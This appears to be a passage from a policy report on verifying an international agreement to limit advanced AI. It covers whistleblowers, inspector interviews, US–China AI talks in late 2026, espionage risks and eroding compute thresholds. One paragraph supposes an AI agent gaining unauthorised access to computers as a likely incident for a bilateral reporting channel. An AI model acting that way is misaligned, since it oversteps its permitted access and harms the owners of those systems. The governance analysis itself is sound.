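The risks to a whistleblower can be extreme. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case shows that one junior employee can expose a state secret, and why few people try. A programme to encourage whistleblowers would need a way for them to make contact that their state can't monitor, and would need to offer them and their families a new home and income. The verifier should treat a report as a reason to inspect, not as proof, because a rival could send false reports.

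The verifier should pick interviewees at random from payroll and door-access records, and include electricians and technicians as well as researchers. It can ask each of them the same ordinary questions, such as when a hall opened or who worked nights in May. It can then compare the answers with one another and with the logs, since dozens of people would find it hard to keep a rehearsed story consistent.

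People may not speak freely in an interview if their government is present. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people privately, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many Iraqi scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because a private conversation would have put them under suspicion at home. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviewing everyone in a job category, not just suspects, helps protect honest witnesses from being singled out.

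### The US–China talks as of December 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start regular talks, which the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. China also announced a November round and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

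US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account mentioned chips (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should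 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

Press accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders but no separate session of the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place in any other form. The accounts don't mention hardware verification.

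The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, though the two sides had not settled its details when the leaders met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Such reports would be an early kind of declaration, but neither government could check whether the other's were complete.

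Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump's public position supports that view. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The leaders may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

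### Spying, concentrated power and outdated limits

Governments may fear that inspectors will spy. An inspector in a frontier data centre is close to model weights worth billions of dollars, and could learn where to aim a cyberattack or a missile. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft. The usual reply is that the operator controls what leaves the building and devices report only a pass or a fail.

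The worry has some precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A well-designed device limits what a measurement reveals, but it can't stop an inspector from remembering a site's floor plan. States could more easily accept that risk at a few declared sites than at military ones.

Critics also object that monitoring would concentrate power. Under the draft, two governments could decide who may own large numbers of AI chips, monitor researchers, and shut out countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might give irreversible power to the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten of them. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Baker and colleagues would also require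 several parties to approve any enforcement action, and would leave small users alone.

Whether that reply convinces people depends on how likely they think superintelligence is. Those who expect it within a few years may accept the new powers as the smaller danger, while those who doubt it is coming see permanent surveillance set up against an imaginary threat. The looser scheme gives governments less power and is easier to defend to both groups.

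Better training methods could also make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft requires no monitoring below that level. After two and a half years, one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed sevenfold by itself.

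The draft has two remedies. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for thirty days, after which the council would have to agree to keep them lower. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since consumer computers would otherwise become powerful enough to matter.

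The restrictions on research are probably the weakest part of the plan. Accelerators are expensive and come from a handful of factories, whereas an idea can spread in a conversation, and a researcher can test a small version on a laptop. If the restrictions only halved the rate of progress, so that the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third every two years instead of every year, the 10²⁴ limit would shrink to 10²² in a little over eight years. That would give governments more time, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues want to allow for.
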